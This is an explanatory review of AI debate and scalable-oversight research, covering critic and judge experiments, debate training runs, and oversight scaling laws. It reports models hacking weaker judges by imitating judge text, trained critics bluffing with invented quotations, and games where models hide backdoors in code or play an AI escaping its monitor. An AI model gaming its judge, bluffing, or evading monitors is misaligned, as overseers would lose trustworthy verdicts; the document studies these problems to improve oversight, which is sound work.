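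In the table's three successful pairings, the critic was right about as often as the judge that had read the whole debate. A supervisor could have skipped the judge and accepted the critic's opinion, much as many of Bowman's participants may have accepted their assistant's answers. That is fine while critics are honest, but no critic in the experiment had a reason to mislead, so the results don't show how well the judges' checking would have protected them from one that did.

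### Why the rebuttals added nothing

Elasky and colleagues also tested a shorter version, in which the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement. In the successful pairings, the judge reached the same verdict as after a full debate 94% to 99% of the time, and macro-F1 was statistically indistinguishable. For the Claude pairing, the short version cost about half as much per puzzle. Extra computation alone didn't explain the benefit. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant with its own solution brought no clear gain for one Qwen pairing and lowered macro-F1 for the other.

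Kenton and colleagues and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also found no benefit from extra turns when they tested shorter debates. In theory, each further exchange lets the judge settle harder questions by breaking down a claim that is too large to check. But a bug in a short program can usually be shown with an input on which the program fails, so a second round adds little. Elasky and colleagues limit their conclusion to the use of existing models, since rebuttals might still matter in training.

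Debate experiments also need a sound answer key. In earlier debates on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, judges appeared to approve 90% of wrong solutions, compared with 30% when they saw only the code. Elasky and colleagues traced this to the benchmark, which had counted some correct readings of the instructions as judge errors. One task describes a date range that includes both ends, so 1 to 10 January should give ten days, but its test accepts only nine. An automated review flagged problems in 57% of the 1,140 tasks.

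### Consultants who try to agree

If judges do little more than adopt the better-informed model's view, the models could try to resolve their disagreement together instead of competing. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. Two consultants start with different answers. In each of up to five turns, they identify the claim on which their disagreement rests, then each keeps its answer or adopts the other's. A weaker judge reads the discussion and gives the final answer.

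The researchers used 620 questions from three very hard science and general-knowledge tests, choosing questions that exactly one of the two consultants answered correctly. The judges in the main experiment were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
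| Two consultants arguing separately | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| The better consultant alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Debate did badly in this setting. Choosing between the two consultants' answers at random would have been 50% accurate. Judges were more accurate on average when each consultant made its own case without replying to the other, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that rebuttal exposes errors.

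Disagreement resolution scored 12.9 points higher than debate, but the judge contributed almost nothing to this gain. The consultants reached agreement on at least 96% of questions, and GPT-4o-mini then adopted their shared answer at least 99.5% of the time. The method's 62.1% score therefore mostly measures how often the consultants agreed on the correct answer. On average, a pair did slightly worse than its better member had done alone, though the GLM and Kimi pair did slightly better. The method is close to "multi-agent debate" with a judge added.

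Jiang and colleagues also compared judges of three strengths with the GPT-4o and Claude pair. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges and lost to it by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the stronger ones. A judge that copies the consensus scores about the same whatever its ability, while a better judge gains more from a debate. Because the comparison is with debate, these results don't show that the stronger judges would have done better alone.

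The researchers assume that consultants are broadly honest, but an oversight method must also work when they aren't. A judge who approves every consensus will accept a false claim if two models agree on it.

### Where people and model judges part ways

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that both human and model judges were generally more accurate after debate than after assigned consultancy when they could not see the text. The GPT-4 debates of 2023 were an exception. Rahman and colleagues saw a similar pattern on disputed factual claims with GPT-4o and a small Qwen model as judges. As with people, a correct consultant raised these judges' accuracy and a wrong one lowered it sharply, while debate gave steadier results.

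The results conflict on questions where nothing is hidden from the judge. Debate helped the human judges studied by Carro and colleagues, but most model judges in that study and in the one by Kenton and colleagues gained little. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the gap between judge and debaters is neither very small nor very large. Their human judges don't fit this explanation well, since they presumably faced the largest gap and still benefited.

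The kind of disadvantage a judge has may matter more than how large the disadvantage is. A debater can supply missing facts, such as the history of Concorde, but a model that can't follow a deduction gains little when a debater points out the faulty step. On this view, the people in that study were more like the judges of hidden-text debates than the model judges of logic problems, and their improvement provides little evidence about whether people could supervise reasoning they couldn't do themselves.

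The programming results conflict in the opposite direction. In 2024, critiques made no significant difference when OpenAI's contractors had to pick the working one of two programs, but in 2026 the Qwen judge did clearly better with critiques on similar problems. The 2026 critics were stronger, and they also gave an overall verdict on the solution, which a judge could check or simply adopt, while the 2024 critic only listed flaws.

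The finding that extra rounds add nothing doesn't fully apply to people. In the student debates, judges had stopped too early in a third of the cases they got wrong. In the experiments with model judges, the debaters were models that had been prompted to debate but not trained to reply to an opponent or to improve after losses.

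## Training language models to debate

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed "training agents via self play on a zero sum debate game". In self-play, a model argues against a copy of itself and learns from the verdicts. A prompted debate shows only how a model argues before this training. Training reinforces whatever wins, so the model might get better at finding real flaws, or it might learn judge hacking, which means winning the judge's approval through the judge's errors instead of through better answers, much as Wen's models did with human checkers.

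Khan and colleagues picked the most persuasive of several speeches, which imitates training to some extent. But this method can only pick speeches that the model already sometimes writes. Training changes a model gradually and can produce behaviour that the original model would almost never have shown, as Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) point out in *Research update*, an account of their own training runs.

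Training also changes what researchers should measure. Most of the earlier experiments reported judge accuracy as their main result. A developer who trains with debate wants a model that gives better answers by itself, and can drop the debate once training is over. The judge doesn't have to be very accurate for this, as long as its verdicts favour right answers over wrong ones on average. The training studies of 2023 and 2024 still measured judge accuracy, and those of 2026 also measure the model's own answers.

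### The first attempt, with Claude 2

Radhakrishnan (2023) described the first training runs in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. The debaters and the judge were all versions of Claude 2. The questions came from QuALITY, and the judge could not see the story. In earlier attempts at Anthropic, models had failed to engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds. Radhakrishnan therefore had each debater write a single argument without seeing the other's, so there were no rebuttals.

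After each debate, the argument for the judge's preferred answer received a reward, and the other argument received an equal penalty. The reward and penalty grew with the strength of the judge's preference. The judge trained at the same time, but on the correct answers.

Training made the debaters more convincing. Later versions beat earlier ones, and picking the best of several arguments added a further gain. On 500 test questions, judge accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%, even after training on the same answers, so the benefit of reading the arguments grew from about 6 points to 11.

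This is a success for judge training rather than debate training, because each accuracy figure averages over the same mixture of weaker and stronger debaters and only the judge differs. Radhakrishnan found no strong relationship between accuracy and the strength of the debaters, and attributed this to the models' limited ability. Accuracy also fell sharply when one debater was much stronger than the other, as Irving and colleagues had feared.

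### Self-play against a fixed judge

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) kept the judge fixed while the debaters trained, so any change in accuracy had to come from the debaters. They again used hidden QuALITY stories. Debates had two turns, and in the second each side could answer the other's opening speech.

The judge was GPT-4 Turbo. Before fine-tuning, it agreed with a lone consultant too often, 72% of the time. The researchers fine-tuned it on human verdicts from the studies by Michael's and Khan's teams, which made both its verdicts and its stated confidence more accurate.

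The debater was a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. It first learned to imitate transcripts from the same two studies. The researchers then trained it with a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that shows a model pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely. At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued from each of them to a verdict. The reward for a speech, r, was the judge's average final confidence in the debater's answer. Ordinary DPO uses only the fact that one speech did better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference, and trained the model to prefer speech 0 over speech 1 with probability

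1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₀ − r₁)))

If the judge is 60% confident after one speech and 50% confident after the other, the model should learn to prefer the first speech 67% of the time. The debaters' rewards never depended on which answer was correct.

By the end of this training, the debater won 67% of its debates against an average opponent from the tournament, up from 31% at the start. Judge accuracy on 433 questions rose by 4 percentage points, a highly significant change. Arnesen and colleagues trained a consultant in the same way. It also became more persuasive, with the judge accepting its answer about half the time, up from 36%, but judge accuracy did not improve.

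The researchers also tested the trained consultants in pairs to find out why debate did better. The figures are averages across models from different stages of training.

| What the judge read | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two opposing consultants, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Two opposing consultants, side by side | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Seven points of debate's nine-point advantage in accuracy over consultancy came from the judge hearing both sides, without either replying to the other. Judges were also as accurate after one-turn debates, in which neither side could reply, as after two-turn debates. The models wrote what looked like rebuttals, but Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that these affected the verdict.

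Having an opponent may have mattered more during training. The trained debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as it had at first. The trained consultant seemed to quote less, though this trend was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated its first. Debaters' win rates under the original judge and under an untrained GPT-4o were almost perfectly correlated (0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned what persuaded the original judge. An unsupported claim probably looks worse next to a well-supported one, so a debater gains less from making it.

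The debaters were far weaker models than the judge, whose only disadvantage was that it could not read the story. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, given a month after the paper appeared, Julian Michael noted that the results showed a supervisor becoming more accurate, while the goal is to train a model that is itself more accurate. He thought that current models were not very good at debating or judging, and that a competitive result might take as much human feedback as developers invest in RLHF. It was also unclear how choosing between two wrong answers could move a model toward the right one.

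Both training studies assigned each debater an answer, so training could change a model's arguments but not its answer. This design ruled out the result that Michael wanted.

### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, let the model choose its answer. The team at Google DeepMind includes several authors of the 2024 study with weaker judges. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that never changed. Each training game has four steps:

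1. The model plays the solver. It reasons privately, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The same model, with a different prompt, plays the critic. It sees the problem and the solution, reasons privately, and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads the solution and the critique and decides whether the final answer is right. It votes eight times. If six votes favour the solver, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25.
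4. The model learns from its rewards in both roles.

The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The model started slightly below that level and soon overtook it, so for most of the training the judge was supervising a model stronger than itself. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to measure the results.

The experiments compared debate with two alternatives. In one, the solver trained against the judge with no critic. This is RLAIF, and is very close to open consultancy as Roger first proposed it. In the other, the reward came from the true answers instead of the judge, which gives a rough ceiling on what any judge could achieve.

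### Measuring judge hacking

As in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, plain accuracy would flatter a judge that approves everything. Kenton and colleagues therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which depends on all four combinations of verdict and truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct solutions that the judge approves, and FN is the number of correct solutions that it rejects. FP is the number of wrong solutions that it approves, and TN is the number of wrong solutions that it rejects. The coefficient is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts have no relation to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong.

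Here is an invented example with 100 solutions, of which 75 are correct both early and late in training:

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions approved | 65 of 75 | 70 of 75 |
| Wrong solutions approved | 5 of 25 | 20 of 25 |
| Share approved (the solver's reward) | 70% | 90% |
| MCC | 0.63 | 0.19 |

The solver is no better at mathematics, even though its reward has risen by 20 points. A developer who saw only the reward would think training was going well, but the MCC shows that the judge has lost most of its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

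Kenton and colleagues count any decline in the MCC during training as reward hacking. This is a little too broad, because a better solver makes subtler mistakes, and a judge could miss more of them without any model having learned to exploit the judge. The evidence of reward hacking is much stronger when the solver's accuracy also falls.

### Accuracy that lasts

When the solver trained alone, its reward kept rising, but accuracy on unseen problems peaked and then dropped, and the judge's MCC declined steadily. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solver's outputs contained text imitating the judge or the critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

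With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer. Accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there. The peaks were as follows:

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Switching from the judge to the true answers would have gained 4.7 points. Adding the critic gained 2.1 of them:

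(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%

The paper describes this as recovering 45% of the performance gap. The percentage makes a small gain sound large, and it depends heavily on a ceiling that comes from a single training run. If the true ceiling were one point higher, the share would be 37%, and if it were one point lower, 57%. The researchers give a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is really higher than the baseline's, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

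They consider the steadier accuracy more important than the higher peak, and they are right. Finding the peak requires true answers, which developers don't have for the tasks where they would need debate, such as open-ended research. Without those answers, they can't tell when accuracy starts to fall, so they could reach the 72.6% only by happening to stop at the right moment. With the critic, stopping too late reduced accuracy only slightly.

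Slower learning may explain part of the steadiness. To keep two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's, and only half of each batch trained the solver. A solver that learns more slowly also takes longer to find the judge's weaknesses. The three baseline runs differed only in their random seeds, so they don't show how a solver without a critic would have performed at the lower rate. However, later in training, new versions of the model no longer clearly beat nearby earlier ones in either role. The solver and critic both seem to have stopped improving, yet accuracy still didn't collapse, which is evidence against this explanation.

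A second experiment used a much weaker judge. The researchers turned off its reasoning and limited its verdicts to fewer than 50 words, so it was unlikely to solve the problems by itself. Without a critic, the solver hacked this judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting the solver reply to the critic slowed it further, enough that accuracy nearly matched that of the normal judge with a critic. A reply had not helped with the normal judge. Studies of prompted debaters had mostly found no benefit from extra rounds, so this is some of the best evidence that they can help.

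### Why critiques needed a word limit

This did not work at first. In preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques grew longer and longer, their length swayed the judge, and the critic won on almost every problem. The solver had nothing to learn from because it lost whether it was right or wrong. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that the model's accuracy collapsed.

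The critic has a structural advantage because it can tailor its attack to a solution it has already seen, while the solver must prepare for any attack. The word limit reduced that advantage. It applied only to the visible critique, so the critic could still reason privately at any length. Runs with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words reached similar accuracy, although at 150 the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. However, a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead to hacking the judge by default unless the rules restrain the players.

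Even with the limit, the critic was not honest. Its standard instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, and it often did so early in training. Later it rarely conceded, because conceding earned it no reward. Some of its objections identified real gaps in the reasoning, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. Against the weakened judge, it mostly bluffed, inventing quotations and accusing the solver of misreading the question.

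Brown-Cohen and Kenton defend the critic's bluffing up to a point. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts, and they keep only the solver's first answer after training. They still regard the bluffing as one of the main drawbacks of the method. It is also a concern because the same model plays both roles, so the model that developers would release has had long practice at bluffing. Their main argument for debate is that rewarding bad behaviour in training may encourage it elsewhere, but the experiment didn't test whether the critic's habits spread.

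Training also overrode the researchers' instruction to give wrong answers. The solver soon abandoned it and reached about the same peak accuracy as before, since correct solutions were easier to defend. This is a mild test, as the researchers acknowledge, since a prompt is easier to unlearn than a goal that a model acquired in earlier training.

The critic could have been more useful. Elasky and colleagues found that prompted critics helped only when they were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Kenton's model learned to do this reasonably well when the researchers used the true answers to reward it directly for classifying solutions. It improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. Recognizing a wrong solution is a different skill from getting a weaker judge to see the error, and the judge's verdicts may have been too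 inconsistent or too hard to change for the critic to learn the second skill from them.

### A critic that beat the judge while accuracy rose

Wells and colleagues ran a similar but smaller experiment, with a less encouraging result. Their debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, an older set of competition questions. A proposer wrote a solution and a critic argued against it. In a longer version, the proposer then replied and the critic argued last. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B or, for comparison, the Qwen model itself.

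With the Llama judge, the proposer's accuracy rose in both versions, ending higher than that of a proposer trained without a critic but lower than that of one trained on the true answers. These results agree with Kenton and colleagues. But after the first 50 steps of the longer version, the judge's verdicts became much worse, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every proposal in harsh, emotive language, and it often agreed at first, then reversed itself in its final turn. The stronger Qwen judge also got worse in this way, but more slowly and less severely.

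The proposer kept improving under a judge like this because training compared its attempts with one another. It made eight attempts at each problem, and training reinforced those that earned more reward than the average of the eight. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. It rejects most correct solutions, but a correct solution still earns four times as much reward on average as a wrong one, and the proposer learns from that difference. The danger is that the critic eventually becomes so effective that the judge rejects everything, and the difference disappears.

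Wells and colleagues trace the problem to the rules, which rewarded the critic only if the judge rejected the solution, did not penalise false objections, and always let the critic speak last. They suggest penalising objections that the proposer can show to be false, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time, but are unsure whether these changes would make the method robust or lead to an endless series of new exploits.

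They also warn against drawing strong conclusions from the accuracy gains. They ran each protocol only once, with one random seed. They had worked harder on the prompts for debate than for the comparison without a critic, and they had been hoping for a positive result. They did no run in which the critic stayed fixed while the proposer trained, so they could not say whether training the critic helped.

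### Optimising the critic without training

Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, addressed that last question without training any models. For each problem, a debater wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 replies to each critique. A weaker judge read every resulting debate and estimated the probability that the solution was correct. The researchers could simulate a stronger critic by favouring the critiques that led to the lowest probabilities, and a stronger solver by favouring the solutions that scored best against those critiques. Debates with replies required about 52,500 texts per problem and cost $500 per problem for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is why the main study covered only 28 problems, made up of programming tasks, visual puzzles and formal proofs.

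With no critic, choosing the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy on the programming tasks. Adding an ordinary prompted critic removed this effect and raised accuracy. Replacing it with an optimised critic, which in effect gave the judge the most damaging of ten critiques, made almost no further difference on average. In a follow-up analysis posted under the study, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a great deal, while selecting the most damaging critique added little in most settings.

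Despite the average result, optimisation helped on five of the ten programming tasks, because the stronger critiques contained a concrete input on which the program failed. One program was supposed to compute the expected number of steps that a random walk needs to visit every point of a network. The smallest case that reveals the error is three points in a line with the walk starting in the middle, for which the program returns 6. An ordinary critique also calculated 6, and the judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being right. The strongest critique said that the right value was 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

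The correct value is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach an end and an average of four more to reach the other. The critic was right that the program was wrong, but its proof was also wrong. The judge, which had to answer in one word, either missed the critic's error or didn't need to notice it to answer correctly. The error did no harm here, but a judge that accepts a false calculation against a faulty program may also accept one against a correct program.

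Gould and colleagues call their evidence on optimising the critic inconclusive. Their method becomes noisier as the optimisation gets stronger and could easily have missed a small benefit.

### Why the results differ

| | Kenton (2026) | Wells | Gould |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | full training | training, one seed | selection from samples |
| Limit on the critic | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens per turn | one to three paragraphs |
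| Solver's accuracy with a critic | rose, then held | rose | rose |
| Main finding about the critic | kept the judge's verdicts stable | made the judge reject correct solutions | optimising it added little |

Kenton's and Wells's teams disagree less than they seem to. Without a word limit, Kenton's critic also overpowered the judge. Wells's critic could write up to 768 tokens, perhaps 500 to 600 words, several times the limit for Kenton's critic. Length may not fully explain the disagreement, since the critic also spoke last in Kenton's main experiment, but it is the most obvious difference between the two teams' experiments.

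Kenton and colleagues emphasise that the Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems and easily judge the solutions. They believe this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from learning to work within that limit. Kenton's team found that debate's main benefit was preventing a collapse, but accuracy also rose in Wells's runs without a critic, so there was no collapse to prevent.

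Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen models on school mathematics against a range of fixed judges, with no critic. Against a judge with 1.5 billion parameters, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 33% to 9%, while the judge came to accept nearly every answer. Against a judge with 7 billion parameters, the same model's accuracy ended where it had started, and acceptance rose only from 47% to 58%. Both judges were larger than the model, so a model can hack a judge without being more capable than it. Kenton and colleagues had described hacking as worse when the judge is weaker than the model. In Wang's data, the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones predicted how badly it was hacked, but 12 pairings of model and judge were too few to rule out Kenton's explanation. Wells's weaker judge declined faster, which fits either explanation.

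Gould's result conflicts more directly with Kenton's. In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that a fixed critic did no better than having no critic, and concluded that the critic must train alongside the solver. In Gould's study, a fixed critic provided nearly all the benefit. The most likely reason for the difference is that Kenton's team optimised more strongly. A fixed critic and a fixed judge together form a fixed source of reward, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong enough optimisation will find the flaws in any such source. Gould's study chose among ten or twenty solutions, which may be too little optimisation to find them.

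A rough calculation supports this. Researchers use KL divergence, measured in nats, to track how far a model's outputs have moved from their starting point. Choosing the best of n samples moves them by at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 nats for n = 10. In two of Wang's pairings, the trained models had moved between 5 and 16 nats by the time the judge accepted 30% of the wrong answers it would once have rejected. The comparison is imperfect because training also changes outputs in ways that don't affect the reward, but it suggests that Gould's solver stayed much closer to its starting point than a trained one would.

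Selection also treats each problem separately, so unlike training, it cannot produce a trick that works on all of them. Such tricks seem easy to learn. In Kenton's experiments, the ability to earn rewards from the judge carried over to new problems better than the ability to earn rewards for true answers, presumably because a judge has the same weaknesses on every problem, while each problem needs different mathematics.

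The prompts may also matter. Gould's critic was told never to concede, so it was fully adversarial from the start. Kenton's standard critic often conceded at first and became adversarial only through training, so training had more to add. Comparing a fixed critic with a trained one in a full training run, with the same prompt and word limit, would separate these explanations. Kenton and colleagues tried fixed critics only in preliminary runs, and Wells and colleagues said they still wanted to make this comparison.

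## How far the experiments depended on strong models

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, but the first reports of language models trained to argue before a judge came five years later. The inability of 2018's models to argue explains only part of the delay, because people could have played several of the roles all along.

### What researchers said at the time

Irving's team knew of one subject, the game of Go, in which debaters already outperformed people. When AlphaZero, a superhuman game-playing program, recommends a move, a novice can't tell whether the move is good. But a second copy of the program can reply, and the two can play until the game ends, when even a novice can count the score. AlphaZero was in effect already a debate system in which the rules of Go decided the winner, but no comparable system existed for debates in ordinary language.

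Cotra wrote in 2021 that researchers had only just gained access to models that could beat some people at loosely defined tasks such as giving health advice. She thought these models were good enough for useful work, but warned that they might still be too weak to help evaluators, take part in debates or do anything that people couldn't check for themselves. If so, she recommended continuing with ordinary human feedback, since larger models might make the sandwiching projects possible within a couple of years.

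A follow-up proposal that year set out four requirements for a sandwiching project: a trustworthy way to grade the results, a model that can outdo its supervisors, room to improve on simple methods, and a plausible plan for doing so. The proposal warned that strong enough models might be hard to find for subjects such as law and medicine. Even an easier project, in which each supervisor would see only about 200 tokens of a long document, looked doubtful. If one short passage could settle the question, supervision would be too easy, and if the answer required combining several passages, the model might fail.

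In 2022, Bowman and colleagues still described sandwiching as untested and said it was unclear whether suitable tasks and models existed. Their experiment showed that both existed, so the wait Cotra had predicted lasted less than two years.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) makes the strongest claim, that debate and Constitutional AI (Anthropic's method of replacing some human feedback with an AI system's) "can only work on large models". On this view, researchers with only smaller models cannot explore these methods. Anthropic also gave the need for safety research on the most advanced models as a major reason for its existence, so it had a stake in the claim.

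### Which roles needed a language model

Whether the claim is true depends on the role. In the table, a model counts as adequate for a role if it improved on a relevant comparison in at least one setting.

| Role | What it requires | Who or what filled it before | First adequate language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | finding flaws that a reviewer would miss | people | Saunders and colleagues, 2022 |
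| Assistant | knowing more than the user but less than an expert | nobody | Bowman and colleagues, 2022 |
| Judge | telling the sounder case from the weaker one | image classifier, BERT, people | Radhakrishnan, 2023, with training; Khan and colleagues, 2024, without |
| Debater | arguing for either answer and using evidence well | tree search, people | Radhakrishnan, 2023, for single arguments; Khan and colleagues, 2024, for several rounds |
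| Trained debater | improving through a judge's verdicts | BERT agents that selected sentences | Arnesen and colleagues, 2024, for judge accuracy; Kenton and colleagues, 2026, for limiting reward hacking |

The assistant is the role that most clearly had to wait for strong models. A human expert could have pretended to be an unreliable assistant, but would not have made a language model's mistakes, such as recalling obscure facts correctly and then failing at arithmetic. The non-experts in a sandwiching test have to learn to catch those mistakes.

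For debaters, the dates reflect more than model strength. Debates between copies of GPT-4 helped human judges in Khan's first test with people but not in Michael's study, so the design of the debates probably mattered too. The debater that Arnesen and colleagues trained was much weaker than its judge.

The judge seems to need the most ability, since debate did little for the weakest model judges in the studies by Khan's team and by Elasky and colleagues. But people could have filled this role from the beginning, so testing whether a debate helps its judge never required a model judge. Using models as judges made the experiments cheaper and much larger.

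### Experiments that needed no model

In 2019, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* called for debates run entirely with people. The main experiment by Michael and colleagues had people in every role, and it shows how much was possible without a language model. A patient team could have run it in 2018 with any set of long stories and carefully written questions.

Some of the experiments that Irving and Askell proposed remain largely undone. Irving and Askell compared judging debates with forecasting, where a project led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock found amateurs who consistently predicted world events better than many professionals. Brief training also improved people's forecasts for a year or more. Irving and Askell wanted to know whether similar "superjudges" exist, whether training can produce them, and whether someone who judges physics debates well would also judge legal ones well.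 The last question matters because developers would use debate on questions without known answers, where they can't test the judges directly. Later teams selected their judges or combined verdicts, but did not test whether skill at judging carries over between subjects.

In another proposal, Irving and Askell built on a study in which economists answered real job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés. Employers responded differently to white-sounding and African American-sounding names on otherwise identical résumés. Irving and Askell suggested asking people whether to call an applicant back, then adding a few steps of debate. An objection that depended on the name might look plainly racist once someone had to state it. Researchers wouldn't need to know who deserved the job, because most people agree that the name shouldn't matter. Carro and colleagues tested whether debate corrects mistaken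 beliefs, but the beliefs were about technology rather than people.

Physics debates between people, without models, also exposed what may be debate's most serious weakness, the problem of obfuscated arguments. Most of the proposed remedies came from mathematics.

Experiments with human debaters couldn't have revealed what training does to models. In the training runs by Kenton and colleagues, for example, critics learned to win by writing at length, and solvers learned to imitate the judge's own text. A human debater who plays a few dozen games has neither the time nor the incentive to find such tricks. Irving and colleagues predicted in 2018 that training might be unstable, but only training runs could show how it would go wrong.

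### Widening the gap between overseer and system

Strong models are also useful for finding out how oversight changes as the overseer falls further behind. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, matched up to 14 language models against one another in four games. In each game, one side acts as the overseer and the other tries to defeat oversight:

- Mafia: five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
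- Debate: one model argues both sides of a question for three rounds, and another judges.
- Backdoor Code: one model hides a fault in a working program, and another has to spot it. The program must still pass its usual tests but fail on an input that the attacker has chosen.
- Wargames: one model plays an AI system trying to escape from a fictional company, and another plays its monitor. A third narrates five simulated months and decides whether the system escaped.

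The researchers gave every model two Elo ratings in each game, one as overseer and one as opponent. They compared these with the model's Chatbot Arena rating, a rough measure of general ability from a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

In debates on TruthfulQA questions, more capable judges were more accurate, but the debaters' capability made little difference. Results were similar on QuALITY stories and logic problems, but on BoolQ neither the judge's capability nor the debaters' mattered much. Engels and colleagues were not surprised that the debaters' capability had little effect, since the two sides work against each other. Khan and colleagues, however, had found that accuracy on QuALITY rose as debaters became more persuasive. The newer study by Engels and colleagues used only 20 questions from each dataset, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

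The Backdoor Code results were less reassuring, because attackers gained more from general ability than overseers did. Stronger attackers did better mostly because they were more likely to write faults that worked. Their working faults were no harder to spot than those of weaker models.

The researchers then used these trends to study oversight in several steps. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted model for the next step. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. Suppose an overseer beats an equally capable system 91% of the time, and an extra 100 points of general ability adds 100 points to a model's rating in either role. Against a system 400 points stronger, the overseer wins 50% of the time. With one intermediate model halfway between them, each step succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With two evenly spaced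 intermediate models, each step succeeds 82% of the time, but all three succeed only 56% of the time, so one intermediate model is best here. The calculation assumes that the steps fail independently and that a model that passes its check can be trusted to check the next.

Engels and colleagues estimated the chance of successfully overseeing a system 400 points stronger, using the best number of steps for each game:

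| Game | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Under the Elo formula, a 400-point lead means voters would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time. The chance of success generally fell as the gap grew, although in debate it levelled off near 50%. A judge who guesses at random is right half the time in debate, whereas random play almost never wins the other games, so this levelling off doesn't show that debate is the safest of the four methods.

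These figures are also extrapolations from the fitted lines, and they assume that performance never levels off. The models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377, so no pair was 400 points apart. The figures are too speculative to use for predicting how likely oversight of a future system is to succeed. The method is more useful than the figures, and it requires weak models as much as strong ones, because an experiment with a single pair of models can't show how success changes with the gap between them.

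### When models outperform the experts

Sandwiching needs a model that is strong enough, but it fails if the model becomes too strong. Bowman and colleagues treated the experts' judgment as the upper limit on the quality of supervision, so oversight that improves beyond that limit looks worse. Suppose that experts answer 85% of the questions in a field correctly. Non-experts with a perfect oversight method would get every question right, but the experts would mark 15% of their answers wrong. A method that reproduced the experts' mistakes would score 100%.

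In 2022, Bowman's assistant was well below this limit on exam questions. By 2026, models had passed it on some biology tests. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, even novices using these models outscored specialists on those tests. The specialists worked under a time limit, so more time might restore some of their lead. But a few hours of a specialist's work costs much more than an answer key, and the lead will shrink again with better models.

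Researchers have several substitutes for experts. A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language, and it remains reliable no matter how much smarter than people the proof's author is. It can't check whether the formal statement captures the question people meant to ask. Tests for computer programs cover more practical work but are easier to get wrong, as Elasky and colleagues learned from the faulty tests in BigCodeBench.

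Both substitutes work best on the tasks that least need oversight. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* pointed out that if developers had a source of correct answers, they could train models on it directly. Experiments on mathematics and code withhold the correct answers during training or judging, then use them to measure the result. Researchers hope that a method that works there will also work on a legal opinion or a research plan. Cotra had wanted to practise on tasks like these, which no simple program can grade.

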